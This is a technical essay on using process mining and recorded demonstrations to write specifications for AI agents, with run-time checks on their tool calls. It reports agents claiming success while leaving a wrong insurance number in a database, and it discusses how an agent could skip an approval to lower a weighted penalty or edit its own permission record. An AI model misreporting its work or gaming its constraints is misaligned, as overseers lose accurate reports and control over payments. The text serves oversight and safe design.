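Researchers often test their methods on public logs, including those from the BPI Challenge, a contest in which analysts study a real organisation's data. In the table below, the counts for the full 2012 loan log and the 2019 purchasing log come from *Conformance Checking Approximation using Subset Selection and Edit Distance* (2019). The narrower count for the 2012 loans comes from *Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models* (2025). *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (2020) gives the figures for the 2017 loans and for a hospital's sepsis patients,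 and *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) gives those for building permits.

| Log | Activities | Cases | Variants | Cases per variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans 2012 | 23 | 13,087 | 4,336 | 3.0 |
| Loans 2012, application status only | 10 | 13,087 | 17 | 770 |
| Loans 2017, application status only | 10 | 31,509 | 102 | 309 |
| Purchasing 2019 | 42 | 251,734 | 11,973 | 21 |
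| Sepsis patients | 16 | 1,050 | 845 | 1.2 |
| Building permits 2015, one of several logs | 396 | 753 | 752 | 1.0 |

The first two rows describe the same loan applications. The number of variants drops from 4,336 to 17 when an analyst keeps only changes in an application's status and leaves out the offers and the staff's work on each file. A specification could list 17 routes for an agent that only updates statuses, but 4,336 are too many to list sensibly for an agent that does the work behind those updates.

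The common rule of thumb that 20% of variants cover 80% of cases fails badly in hospitals. *An empirical investigation of different classifiers, encoding and ensemble schemes* (2020) reports that it took 635 of the sepsis variants to cover 80% of the patients. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* describes a department where the most common path accounts for only 75 of 1,754 visits and the ten most common paths cover 21.3%.

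Patients who take different paths may still share steps. *Optimizing Sepsis Care through Heuristics Methods in Process Mining* (2023) found at least one of three blood measurements in 844 of the 845 sepsis variants, so a single constraint can hold for almost all of them. The paper also calls antibiotics seemingly unavoidable, but it counts them in only 823 of the 1,050 cases. The other 227 patients may not have needed antibiotics, may have received them without a record, or may have had poor care.

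Some variation is deliberate. In *BPI Challenge 2019 Dataset*, van Dongen describes roughly four types of flow in the purchasing log of a coatings and paints maker. One type requires the invoice to come after the goods, while another allows it to come first, so the same order of events can be correct for one item and a violation for another.

The headline of IT Leaders' *“標準業務”を可視化したら188万通りのプロセス* (2026) gives a much larger figure, 1.88 million different processes found in an analysis of supposedly standard work. The article reports on a Tokyo conference held by Celonis, a process-mining company, where the insurer MS&AD, Panasonic Digital and the electronics distributor Macnica described their projects. The figure counts different paths, which need not be departures from a rule, and the headline doesn't give the number of cases. If there were two million cases, nearly every one was unique,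 but if there were 200 million, each path had more than a hundred cases on average. The figure also depends on which activities the software counted, as it did with the loan log.

Reviewing every variant is impractical even for the purchasing log. Its 11,973 variants would take about 2,000 hours at ten minutes each, roughly a person's working year. Asking about constraints is quicker, because one answer about unapproved payments can settle hundreds of variants.

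### Five kinds of deviation

The answer depends on why the deviation happened. For a task specification, five kinds are worth separating:

- a legitimate exception, which follows a valid rule that the model leaves out;
- a useful workaround, in which someone deliberately departs from the usual procedure to get the work done, without breaking a normative rule;
- an error, which nobody intended;
- a breach, in which someone knowingly breaks a normative rule;
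- a fault in the log, where the work was normal but the record is wrong.

Van der Aalst and Carmona give a simple example of a faulty record, in which someone swaps the day and month when typing a date.

Researchers usually define workarounds more broadly. Outmazgin and Soffer's *A process mining-based analysis of business process work-arounds* uses the term for any case in which employees deliberately deviate from the required procedure, including breaches. The narrower definition here is more useful for an agent, which can safely skip a customary step but not a legal duty.

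In the invoice log, managers approved the six invoices of variant 3 before a clerk had matched them. This order may be wrong if the log stored only dates. A manager about to go on holiday may have approved a stack of invoices, expecting the clerk to match them before paying. If company policy requires the approver to look at the finished match, these approvals were breaches or errors. None of the six led to a query, so the log doesn't show whether a manager would have withdrawn an approval after a bad match.

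The double payment in variant 5 is easier to sort out, because the company can check its bank statement. One transfer means the log contains a duplicate. Two transfers that add up to the invoice amount suggest instalments, which are legitimate if the contract allows them. Two transfers of the full amount mean the supplier received too much, unless the bank returned the first one. The statement won't show whether an overpayment was a mistake or fraud.

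Variant 4, "receive, match, pay", could be any of the five kinds, because the activity names, their order and their frequency would be the same in every row of this table.

| Kind | What may have happened | Evidence that would show it | Consequence for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate exception | A director had approved the rent for the whole year. | The lease and the director's approval | It may pay rent that the approval covers. |
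| Useful workaround | The manager was away, and an authorised deputy approved by phone. | The deputy's account and the policy on deputies | It needs a way to reach the deputy and record the answer. |
| Error | The clerk confused the list of matched invoices with the list of approved ones. | The clerk's account and the layout of the screen | No exception |
| Breach | The clerk knew that approval was missing but wanted to clear a backlog. | Messages, or an interview | No exception |
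| Fault in the log | The manager approved in the system, but the export lost the event. | The original database | No exception, but someone must repair the export. |

The five invoices may have different explanations. Three could be for rent and two a clerk's mistakes, so a company that checks one invoice and generalises from it may permit the mistakes as well.

### Methods for telling them apart

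Clustering groups similar traces, so a reviewer can look at a few groups instead of hundreds of variants. It needs only the log and someone to choose the settings. *Quantifying machine learning-induced overdiagnosis in sepsis* (2021) grouped the treatments of 1,421 patients with and without sepsis using ActiTraC, a program that looks for groups that each fit a process model well. The researchers allowed at most 24 groups of at least four traces each, and chose the settings by comparing the accuracy of the resulting models. That accuracy measures how easy the groups are to model, not whether anyone should have treated the patients that way, so a reviewer needs other grounds for permitting a variant. A minimum of four traces would also prevent the single double payment from forming its own group.

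Context data can help explain an exception. If all five unapproved invoices came from the landlord, it becomes much more likely that they were for rent. The purchasing log is more explicit. Each item has fields that show which type of flow applies, so an analyst can separate invoices that correctly arrived before the goods from those that should have arrived later. Most logs have no such fields, so the analyst has to guess which data matter.

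*Business Process Variant Analysis based on Mutual Fingerprints of Event Logs* (2019) divides a log of traffic fines into 21,243 fines of at least 50 euros and 129,127 smaller ones, then looks for differences in the order and duration of activities. The larger fines followed 159 different traces and the smaller ones 169. The whole log has 231 traces, so 97 occur in both groups and don't reveal the size of the fine. The researchers chose the 50-euro threshold in advance. Their method describes how two groups differ, but a difference may reflect a rule, a habit or the sort of people who get large fines. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019), a survey of such methods, found that most had been tested on at least one real log. Those tests are good evidence that the methods can find differences, but finding a difference is only the first step in deciding whether to allow it.

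Comparing outcomes seems more promising, since a harmful deviation should have worse results. This requires a record of the outcome and someone to define a good one. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations* labels 47%, 17% or 35% of the same 4,685 loan cases as positive, depending on which of three formulas it applies. *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (2021) learns from good and bad traces together, and for sepsis patients it separates them by how long the case took. Speed is easy to measure, but it can make a harmful deviation look good, because a clerk who skips an approval also finishes sooner.

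Outcomes are also weak evidence about rare harms. If one unapproved invoice in a thousand is fraudulent, a sample of five has about a 0.5% chance of including any fraud, and a sample of a thousand still has a 37% chance of including none. Clerks may also skip approval only for suppliers they trust, which could make the unapproved invoices look safer than the approved ones. An agent that skipped approval for every supplier would not get the same results.

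#### Constraints from reference models

A reference model is a template for how a type of process, such as purchasing or invoicing, should run. It provides a standard independent of the habits of the clerks whose work is logged. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations*, by Rebmann, Kampik and colleagues, turns a large collection of these models into constraints and selects the ones that apply to a given log.

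Their program first extracts the constraints that hold in every run of a model. A constraint can concern two activities, concern the steps for a single type of object (an order must exist before anyone approves it), relate different types of object, or limit a step to a role. The program merges near-duplicates and drops weaker constraints that stronger ones imply. It then uses a language model to match the constraints' wording to the log's, so that a constraint about checking an order can apply to "examine purchase order". Finally, it ranks the constraints by how closely the wording matches and how many models contain them, removes contradictions, and checks the traces against the constraints.

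For their main test, Rebmann and colleagues took 1,500 models by academic users of a commercial drawing tool and assumed that these showed good practice. They generated a log from each model and damaged about half the traces by adding, removing or swapping events or changing who did them. The program had to find the damage using constraints from other models. At the setting they preferred, it found 81% of the violations and half of its reports were correct, averaged over the logs and the four types of constraint. But when all four types are added together, the program made about 289 correct reports and 631 false ones for the average log, and missed 78 violations. More than two thirds of its reports were therefore false alarms.

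The method did much better on standard work. It found all 246 violations in an order-handling log with no false alarms, but only 56% of those in a process for calculating parental-leave compensation, where 70% of its reports were wrong. The test contained no legitimate exceptions, because the researchers counted everything the original model didn't allow as a violation. It therefore measures how well the method notices deviations, but hardly tests whether it can tell legitimate exceptions from violations.

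Rebmann and colleagues applied about 4,000 proprietary reference models to 15,182 purchasing cases in which the invoice should follow the goods. In 10,722 cases, or 71%, nobody confirmed an invoice after creating it. The share is so high that the company probably either doesn't use that step or records it elsewhere. In 940 cases the log has no record of an invoice being created, which could easily be a gap in the data. Rebmann (2024) presents these checks in *Semantics-Aware Event Data Transformation for Process Mining* as a way to find data-quality problems as well as non-compliance.

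A specialist confirmed that all the violations listed for a second log, from a software company's sales process, showed a lack of discipline. This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion, and nobody had yet tried the method in an organisation's daily work. The method also leaves out limits on time and amounts, because these rarely appear in reference models and differ between companies. An agent would need to get its approval limits elsewhere.

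#### Detecting workarounds

Other researchers look for workarounds directly. *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, by van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues, describes 22 patterns in event logs that may indicate a workaround. In a later study of two hospital departments, van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues used the patterns to identify 11 types of workaround with little prior knowledge of the processes. The patterns make interviews more efficient because the analyst can ask a nurse about a particular sequence of events instead of asking whether nurses ever bend the rules.

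Neural networks can also do the sorting. *Machine learning in business process management* (2024), a literature review, describes a 2022 method in which one network removes noisy cases and a second sorts the rest by type of workaround. The first network may discard the unusual cases that most need a decision, and the second must be trained on examples that someone has already classified.

Some workarounds don't show up in event logs. Outmazgin and Soffer started from a list of six types and detected four of them in five real processes, but the other two leave no trace in the logs. A program also can't easily detect intent, which separates a workaround or a breach from an error. This may be why Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, combined different research methods to study nurses in a Dutch hospital, whereas earlier work had relied on observation and interviews.

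#### Review by people who know the work

*Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a case study of a small or medium-sized company, compared the official process with the recorded one and concluded that people must interpret the results. Interpretation was harder because the official model was incomplete, so legitimate work that nobody had written down looked like a deviation.

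A useful review needs at least the clerk, who can explain what happened, and the process owner, who can say what the company permits. The clerk may have a reason to call a breach a workaround, and the process owner may not know about the phone calls that keep the process running. An analyst can show them both each of the twelve irregular invoices, along with the bank record and any messages. For larger logs, the analyst can draw a random sample from each type of violation and add extra cases where the amounts are high. A vague question such as "Is this normal?" can get the answer "Yes" even for a bad habit, because many bad habits are normal practice.

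### Common practice and good practice

A long-standing habit can still be unsafe. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organisations come to accept danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The joint's rubber seals were not supposed to erode, but when seals from earlier flights came back damaged, engineers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and approved further flights. Each safe return made similar damage easier to accept, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

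Vaughan also found that NASA's staff had largely followed their own procedures, so checking their work against those procedures would probably have revealed little. Comparing outcomes would have been reassuring at any time before the last flight. The invoice process could drift in the same way. If five unapproved payments cause no trouble, there may be twenty next year, and at some point a mining program will classify approval as optional. An agent that learns from that log will then be instructed that approval is optional.

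Research on *work as imagined* and *work as done* supports a more generous view of deviations. Work as imagined is what managers and the writers of procedures think happens, while work as done is what people actually do. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who helped popularise the distinction, argues that procedures can't cover every situation and that work usually succeeds because people keep adjusting to conditions. Trade unions rely on this in a work-to-rule, a protest in which employees reduce output by following every rule exactly. An agent that followed the manual exactly might refuse to pay a correct invoice because the supplier had mistyped the order number.

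On both arguments, the same behaviour can be useful one day and disastrous the next. They differ on what to presume about a deviation nobody can explain. Hollnagel's presumption in favour of the worker is reasonable for an experienced clerk, because the clerk decides each time whether the shortcut is safe. An agent whose specification copies the shortcut may take it thousands of times without knowing, as the clerk does, when to stop. Unexplained deviations should therefore stay forbidden for agents until someone justifies them. But Hollnagel's argument is a good reason to find out what problem the clerks were solving and to give the agent an authorised way to solve it.

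*The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) followed ten healthcare workarounds over time. Some remained stable, while others changed suddenly, gradually or only for a while. Workers seemed to adopt them out of individual need rather than by copying a colleague. This fits Hollnagel's account well, but it doesn't refute Vaughan's argument, which concerns what an organisation learns to tolerate, however each person started. Because workarounds can change over time, there is also a practical reason to check when each one was used. If clerks skipped a step only during a three-week system failure, the specification shouldn't let the agent skip it all year.

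### Four ways to write an exception

Suppose the review finds that the five unapproved invoices were indeed rent. The company can write this into the agent's specification in four ways.

| Method | For the rent invoices | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra path | Allow payment straight after matching. | The path is open to every invoice. |
| Condition | Allow it only if a standing approval covers the payment. | The company must keep the data correct and current. |
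| Weighted penalty | Allow it, but count it against the agent. | The agent can trade the violation for something else. |
| Duty to stop and ask | Hold each payment until a person decides. | Delay and staff time |

An extra path is the easiest to add. In the Petri net for invoices, it takes one new transition from *matched* to *paid*. But the token carries no information about the supplier, so the agent could use the new route for any invoice, and a conformance check would not flag it. Paths also combine, so six independent shortcuts at different points allow 64 routes, most of which nobody has reviewed. This method therefore suits only exceptions that are harmless for every case, such as variant 3 if the owner decides that approval and matching can happen in either order. In Declare, the owner would leave out the rule about their order.

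A condition keeps the exception narrow. With ∧ for "and", the approval rule becomes

□((pay ∧ ¬covered) → ◆approve)

where "covered" is true if a standing approval is in force for that supplier and amount. Every other payment still needs an earlier approval of its own. Rebmann and colleagues use conditions in a similar way for roles, for example to forbid anyone but a manager to decide on an application. Conditions can also allow small differences. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a set of test data for detecting financial risk, requires the amounts on the order, the goods receipt and the invoice to agree within a tolerance.

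The condition depends on accurate data, so someone has to end the standing approval when the lease ends and update it when the rent rises. The agent must not be able to edit the record, or it could give itself permission. If the record is missing, "covered" should be false, so that the ordinary rule applies. The condition would also let the agent pay the same month's rent twice, so the specification needs a separate limit on the number of payments. A company with hundreds of exceptions may end up with conditions that no single person understands.

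A weighted penalty expresses a preference, so an agent minimising its total penalty can skip a required step to avoid other penalties. Suppose a missing approval adds 10 points and each day of late payment adds one. If the manager is absent, the agent gets a lower total by paying without approval once the invoice would otherwise be 11 days late. Raising the approval penalty to 100 points only moves that threshold to 101 days. Penalties are useful for choosing between acceptable options, such as two permitted payment routes with different fees. Approval needs a separate rule, as does the limit on double payments.

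Until the reason for a deviation is known, it is best to require the agent to stop and ask. The trigger has to be something the agent can check, such as "no approval on record", because agents often fail to notice that they should ask. The specification also has to name who may answer and keep the payment on hold if nobody does. If 5% of 10,000 monthly invoices lacked approval and each question took five minutes to answer, staff would spend about 42 hours a month answering. Suppliers would wait longer for their money, and some might charge late fees.

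The answers can reduce the number of questions over time. If the owner gives the same answer for the landlord every month and can name the director's approval as the reason, the company can replace the question with a condition. The reason matters more than the run of identical answers, because a tired reviewer may approve everything. That would repeat Vaughan's problem, with formal approval for each payment. The company can test for this by occasionally sending the reviewer an invoice that should be refused, with the payment blocked.

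## Agents built from mined or recorded human work

After a company has mined its rules and decided on the exceptions, someone still has to build a working agent from the result. Several research groups published attempts in 2026. One started with an event log, and others recorded a person or a stronger agent doing a task once. The records supplied much of the procedure in these projects, but people or language models supplied most of the limits.

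### From a project's history to five agents

Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026) describe PM4AA, a method for turning an event log into running agents, in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*. They tried it on Commitizen, an open-source tool that helps programmers describe their code changes in a standard format. The project is on GitHub, which records every change to the code (a commit) and every bug report or request (an issue). From eight years of this history, they extracted 21,488 events involving 1,459 issues, 2,765 commits and 589 user accounts. They used an object-centric log because a single bug fix can involve an issue, several commits and several people.

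The history doesn't record the type of task behind each commit, so a program reads it from the commit message. Many messages begin with a label, such as "feat" for a new feature, "fix" for a repair or "docs" for documentation. These labels identified the task type of 1,721 commits, or 62%.

The program then assigns each user to exactly one role. It tries the rules in a fixed order, starting with the first row of this table.

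| Role | Rule | Users | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Automated account | 6 | 3,394 |
| Issue reporter | No commits | 425 | 16,037 |
| Maintainer | At least 20 commits, of at least three types | 8 | 2,149 |
| Quality engineer | Mostly testing | 37 | 194 |
| Technical writer | Mostly documentation | 23 | 71 |
| Feature developer | Mostly new features | 20 | 100 |
| DevOps engineer | Mostly build and release work | 4 | 15 |
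| Contributor | Everyone else | 66 | 236 |

The researchers chose the roles and the thresholds, which they describe as pragmatic, and used the log to sort users into those roles. The roles describe what users did, not what they were allowed to do. A GitHub project's owners decide who can merge code, so someone with 19 commits may have that permission while someone with 30 does not.

Next, the program makes a separate log for each role, containing every event that involved at least one user with that role. An event that involves users with different roles therefore appears in more than one log, which is presumably why the eight logs total 22,196 events, 708 more than the original. This overlap may also explain why the generated description of the issue reporter includes a sequence of reviewing, merging and closing, although no issue reporter made a commit. An agent that works from this description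 could treat merging as part of its job, when the log only showed that a reporter was involved in some way.

For each role, PM4AA builds a directly-follows graph that keeps track of objects, a flowchart made with the inductive miner, and a set of Declare constraints. The graph leaves out activities and arrows that account for less than about 2% of the role's events. For issue reporters, that excludes anything that happened fewer than about 320 times in eight years. A language model also uses each role's statistics to write a description of it. IBM's coding assistant BOB then reads all of this and writes the agents' code.

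The finished application has five agents. One "implementation agent" replaces the feature developers, contributors, maintainers and DevOps engineers, because their work looked similar and the researchers wanted a practical application rather than a copy of the organisation. Merging these roles is sensible for dividing up work, but it removes the distinction between maintainers and people who contributed once, which is probably where authority differed most.

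### Where the agents' prohibitions came from

Bala and colleagues intended the Declare constraints as guardrails, but six of the eight roles had only one type of activity in their logs, so there was no order of activities to learn. Only the bots and the issue reporters had informative constraints.

Even those constraints could be weak evidence of a rule, because the minimum support was 0.5. At that threshold, "approve before pay" would count as a rule in the invoice log even if half the invoices had been paid without approval.

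The paper shows one constraint, which requires the activity "closed" to occur at least once. This reasonably describes issues that people eventually deal with, but it is a poor instruction because an agent could comply by closing every issue on arrival and would violate it by leaving a difficult one open.

The generated specification for the issue reporter is more careful. It has the agent summarise issues, ask clarifying questions, find duplicates and suggest labels. Under "don't", it lists making deep code changes directly and closing issues without strong evidence that they are resolved.

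Neither prohibition follows from the printed constraint, and the second is in tension with it. Ordinary Declare constraints on activity names couldn't express either one, because no activity in the log represents "strong evidence" or a "deep" change. The ban on code changes may come from issue reporters having made no commits, but the researchers defined the role that way. The language models could also have produced both prohibitions from general knowledge of how software teams work. Bala and colleagues write that the constraints added policy checks and approval steps to the application, but they don't trace any prohibition to a constraint.

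Both prohibitions seem sensible, and a project owner might well approve them, but the owner would have only their wording to examine. With a mined rule, the owner can at least look up the cases that broke it and ask why.

#### Three smoke tests and ten readers

The researchers ran three smoke tests, which are quick checks that a program works at all. The application sent a request for a longer readme file to the technical writer, a request for a "hello world" function to the implementation agent, and a crash report to the bot agent, which planned to label the report and assign a reviewer. The researchers counted all three as correct. But the implementation agent handles bug fixes, so sending it the crash report would have been just as defensible, and it is unclear what would have counted as a failure. None of the tests gave an agent a chance to break a rule.

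Ten people (PhD students, teaching assistants and master's students) also read the specifications for four roles and rated them from 1 to 5, without using the running agents. The median rating was 4 for how clearly the specification described the agent's inputs, 4 for how clearly it described the agent's tasks, 3 for whether it would help someone trace a mistake, and 2 for how clearly it showed when the agent could act alone and when it had to wait for a person.

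The technical writer scored 1.5 on that last question, because readers couldn't tell whether the agent would publish changes or only draft them. The issue reporter, the only role of the four with informative constraints, scored 2.5. The constraints may have helped a little, but so might the nature of the role, and ten readers are too few to tell.

Bala and colleagues conclude that the specifications appear well aligned with human expectations. The ratings for inputs and tasks, which a log of past work can describe fairly well, support this conclusion. However, the rating for autonomy, the part of a specification that sets the agent's limits, does not. The history shows that people changed the documentation many times, but the owners never had to record whether software could change it without asking.

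### Replacing an expert's instructions with a recording

Some tasks don't have a useful event log, especially in old programs that store little about how people use them. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single screen recording could replace the instructions an expert would write. It used 28 workflows in Windows programs, such as adding a patient in dental software, setting up a payroll and saving a text file. Outside experts or operational staff confirmed that 18 represented real work.

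Each workflow has a task contract, which here also includes the input values and the form of the expected answer. A program checks the result without relying on the agent's report. When the task is to add a new patient, the program compares the database before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes. Each run uses a fresh virtual machine, so mistakes in one run can't affect the next.

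The check gives four possible outcomes:

| | Acceptable final state | Unacceptable final state or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | Valid success | Invalid success |
| Agent fails, stops or runs out of time | Valid failure | Invalid failure |

In one invalid success, an agent added a patient and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A conformance check on the order of steps would not have caught the error. A valid failure would have been better for the clinic, because someone could have tried again instead of finding and correcting the record.

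In the first condition, the agents received step-by-step instructions written by people who knew the workflow. In the second, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the steps from one recording of an expert doing the task correctly, and nobody edited them. The recording highlighted mouse clicks but had no keystroke log, so keyboard shortcuts and very fast actions could be hard to see.

The table shows the share of runs that ended in valid success and the share that ended in either kind of invalid outcome. Reintjes and colleagues call the second share the unsafe side-effect rate.

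| Agent | Valid success, expert's steps | Valid success, recorded steps | Unsafe, expert's steps | Unsafe, recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 50.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 46.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 0% |
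| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 tasks with the expert's steps and 14 with the recorded ones. Its valid failures rose from three to eleven, so when it failed with the recorded steps, it mostly gave up without doing damage. GPT-5.4 had no unsafe runs, but it completed only one task in each condition. Newer agents would probably complete more of these tasks with either set of steps.

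The constant unsafe rates are weak evidence that recorded instructions are as safe as an expert's, because each agent ran only once per task and condition. Opus's 10.7% is three runs out of 28, so one different run would have changed it to 7.1% or 14.3%. Opus also had more unsafe runs per completed task with the recorded steps, at three for 14 completed tasks, compared with three for 22 with the expert's steps. Kimi had ten unsafe runs and only seven valid successes with the recorded steps.

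People wrote the task contract in both conditions, and the recording replaced only the procedure. The model that watched the recording also received the task's input values and an example of the expected answer. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a recording can reveal the goal or the forbidden changes. Reintjes and colleagues say so, and warn against treating a recording as a standard of correctness. Their checks ran only after the agent had finished, so they could detect a wrong insurance number but not block it.

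### Turning a demonstration into a reusable skill

Richer recordings may produce better instructions. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a recorder that saves video, still images, mouse actions and keystrokes. Where possible, it also saves the names of buttons and fields, which programs provide for screen readers. In tests with GPT-5.5, removing the still images, the names or the keystroke records lowered the resulting skills' scores by 5 to 11 points out of 100. A written list of actions with the names of the buttons worked better than video alone, which may partly explain why the recordings of the Windows workflows were less useful than an expert's instructions.

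People recorded 350 demonstrations of tasks from two public benchmarks. Most of the recordings are no more than a couple of minutes long. Reviewers discarded any recording that missed an important step or ended in the wrong state, so the collection has no examples of failed work.

Like Task Model Induction, the method uses a language model to turn each recording into a written skill. The model first reads the task's instruction, then looks through the recording, drafts the skill and goes back to the video if anything is unclear. Its guidelines tell it to:

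- replace names, dates and other details of one case with descriptions of the inputs;
- keep calculations, selection rules, quantities and any required order;
- say when to stop and what to check on the screen;
- leave out misclicks and idle actions, unless they teach the agent how to recover.

Under the guidelines, a change in the recording also shows how the interface works but doesn't authorise the agent to make an extra change. If a clerk corrected a supplier's address while paying an invoice, the agent shouldn't conclude that it may edit addresses. This is a good principle, but it came from the researchers, not the recordings. It also needs a clear statement of what the task authorises, which the benchmark's instructions provide but an instruction such as "handle supplier invoices" would not.

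In one demonstration, a person books a restaurant table for ten, finding three alternatives and saving two of them as favourites before confirming the booking. The generated skill includes instructions to check whether the date has reset after each search, leave the original restaurant out of the alternatives and confirm only at the end. It also includes a rule against booking a different time unless the task allows it. One successful booking can't show that other times are forbidden, so the model probably inferred this rule from the instruction and the guidelines. The model doesn't run the skill before handing it over, and the final automated check covers the file's format and the steps taken to write it, but not whether the instructions are right.

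The quality of a skill also depends on which model writes it from the recording. On the 64 tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of office and everyday tasks, GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points from skills it wrote itself, but only 1.1 points from skills that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B wrote from the same recordings.

#### Giving the agent one subtask at a time

A whole skill can be confusing in a long task, because the agent may follow steps from a later stage. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes an agent that receives the details of a demonstration in pieces. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, divides the recording into subtasks:

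d = (s₁, …, s_N), where each sₙ = (ℓₙ, vₙ, uₙ)

Here ℓₙ is the goal of subtask n, vₙ is a criterion for its completion, and uₙ is a list of actions described in words, without screen coordinates. The agent sees every subtask's goal, but only the current subtask's criterion and actions. When it judges that the screen satisfies vₙ, it reports the subtask as complete, and the software shows it the criterion and actions for the next one.

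The researchers trained the agent to give the live screen priority over the demonstration. In the training examples, some demonstrations matched the screen, some partly matched it and some were irrelevant. The demonstrations also left out minor actions, so the agent had to work these out from the screen instead of copying.

In one test, the agent had to choose which bullet a character fires in a computer game. Without a demonstration, it picked the right bullet but attached it to a single copy of the character in one level. With a demonstration, it made the change in the character's reusable template. The two operations look almost identical on the screen.

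The completion criteria resemble the checks in a task contract but are weaker, because a model infers each one from a single successful run and the agent that did the work decides whether it met the criterion. If the recorded clerk glanced at a purchase order and then pressed "approve", the criterion might only require the screen to show "approved", even if the amounts differ.

### How far the gains carry over to new cases

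The table gives average scores out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The first four rows come from *Work2Skill* and the last three from *UI-Mate*, whose agent has 27 billion parameters.

| Tasks and agent | Source of the demonstration | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 MyPCBench tasks, GPT-5.5 | Person, same task | 74.73 | 85.27 |
| 64 MyPCBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 | Person, same task | 81.53 | 86.20 |
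| 64 changed versions, GPT-5.5 | Person, original task | 73.45 | 81.75 |
| 64 changed versions, Claude Opus 4.8 | Person, original task | 83.30 | 87.23 |
| 33 long office tasks, Tencent's agent | Stronger agent, same task | 67.85 | 81.14 |
| 30 desktop tasks, Tencent's agent | Stronger agent, same task | 40.27 | 65.75 |
| 10 very long tasks, Tencent's agent | Person, same task | 76.76 | 81.15 |

With a demonstration, the share of tasks with full marks also rose, from 23.4% to 48.4% for GPT-5.5 on the original MyPCBench tasks and from 17.2% to 35.4% for Tencent's agent on the office tasks. Both agents still left more than half of those tasks incomplete.

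The 30 desktop tasks show the largest gain partly because the researchers picked tasks that their agent failed without help but a stronger agent could solve. Even so, scores fell on four of them. The researchers suggest that the agent may have misapplied the demonstration or followed it when it conflicted with the screen.

Most of these tests use the same task for the demonstration and the trial, but an invoice agent will have to handle invoices that differ from the one in its recording. The changed versions of MyPCBench are therefore more informative, because they keep the application but change details such as a flight's destination, the day and the preferred seat. All four models tested still gained between 3.9 and 8.6 points from the original skills, which is good evidence that a skill can carry over to similar cases.

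Some of the changed versions also alter what the agent may do. In one original task, the agent moves an unfinished tax return to the review step without submitting it. In the changed version, it must inspect an earlier year's return without editing anything. A skill for filling in tax returns could lead the agent to edit the return anyway, but the study reports only overall scores for the changed tasks, not how often agents made a forbidden change.

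There is less evidence about human demonstrations for Tencent's agent. People recorded demonstrations of tasks related to 45 of the office tasks, but the researchers tried only ten of these pairs in a pilot. The demonstrations helped on balance once the researchers had repeated the relevant segment to match the number of items in the new task, so that a segment recorded for one record appeared four times if the new task had four. They considered the results too unstable for a main claim. The gains on the 33 office tasks came from using a stronger agent's runs as examples, so they show that the agent can follow a good example, but not that a company can get one by observing its staff.

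### What came from observation and what people supplied

The studies differ in their methods, but they divide the work in a similar way.

| Study | Taken from the records | Supplied from outside the records |
|---|---|---|
| Bala and colleagues | Types of task, common activities and their order, a few constraints | Role names, thresholds, the merging of roles, and probably the prohibitions |
| Reintjes and colleagues | The steps of the procedure | Starting state, goal, inputs, allowed and forbidden changes, final checks |
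| *Work2Skill* | Steps, names of controls, visible signs of completion | The task's instruction, rules about authority, scoring |
| *UI-Mate* | Subtasks, actions, completion criteria | The task's instruction, starting state, scoring |

The event log came closest to supplying limits, because it covered many cases and could show what people regularly did or avoided. But most of the roles did too few different things for this to help. A single recording contains much more detail about how to do the work, but it can't show whether the person always does it that way.

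Software can write some of the missing checks, but someone has to review them. To train its agent, Tencent's team automatically generated tasks, each with a program to judge the result, and kept only those that passed a consistency test. A language model then audited the judging programs and found that about 18% still didn't match the task instructions. Of the faults, 40% were checks that were too strict, 23% were checks that tested nothing meaningful, and 19% were checks on the wrong thing. A check generated this way for a payment task might confirm that the payment exists but not who received it.

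*AppAgent-Claw* (2026) records a sequence of actions once and replays it, and a reviewer only has to confirm which text inputs can safely change in later runs. For an invoice, the reviewer could allow a new invoice number and amount but keep the supplier's bank details fixed. The actions themselves stay the same, which makes the recording less useful when an invoice doesn't match its order, since the agent may then need to do something that wasn't recorded. The reviewer can also be another agent, in which case it's possible that no person has approved which inputs can change.

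## Checking and blocking an agent's actions at run time

The checks in the tests on Windows programs could detect an agent's mistake but not prevent it. An agent changes a company's records only through tool calls, so the software that carries out those calls can prevent a mistake by refusing the call. For example, when an agent requests a payment, a program can check the request against a rule before any money moves.

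### Tool calls as a trace

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each tool call as

cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i)

where nᵢ is the tool's name, aᵢ the arguments the agent passed to it, rᵢ the result and i the call's position in the run. For one invoice, the trace might look like this.

| i | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open invoice | 4071 | supplier, 7,500 euros |
| 1 | compare with order | 4071 | amounts agree |
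| 2 | request approval | 4071, 7,500 euros | approved |
| 3 | pay | 4071, 7,500 euros | sent |

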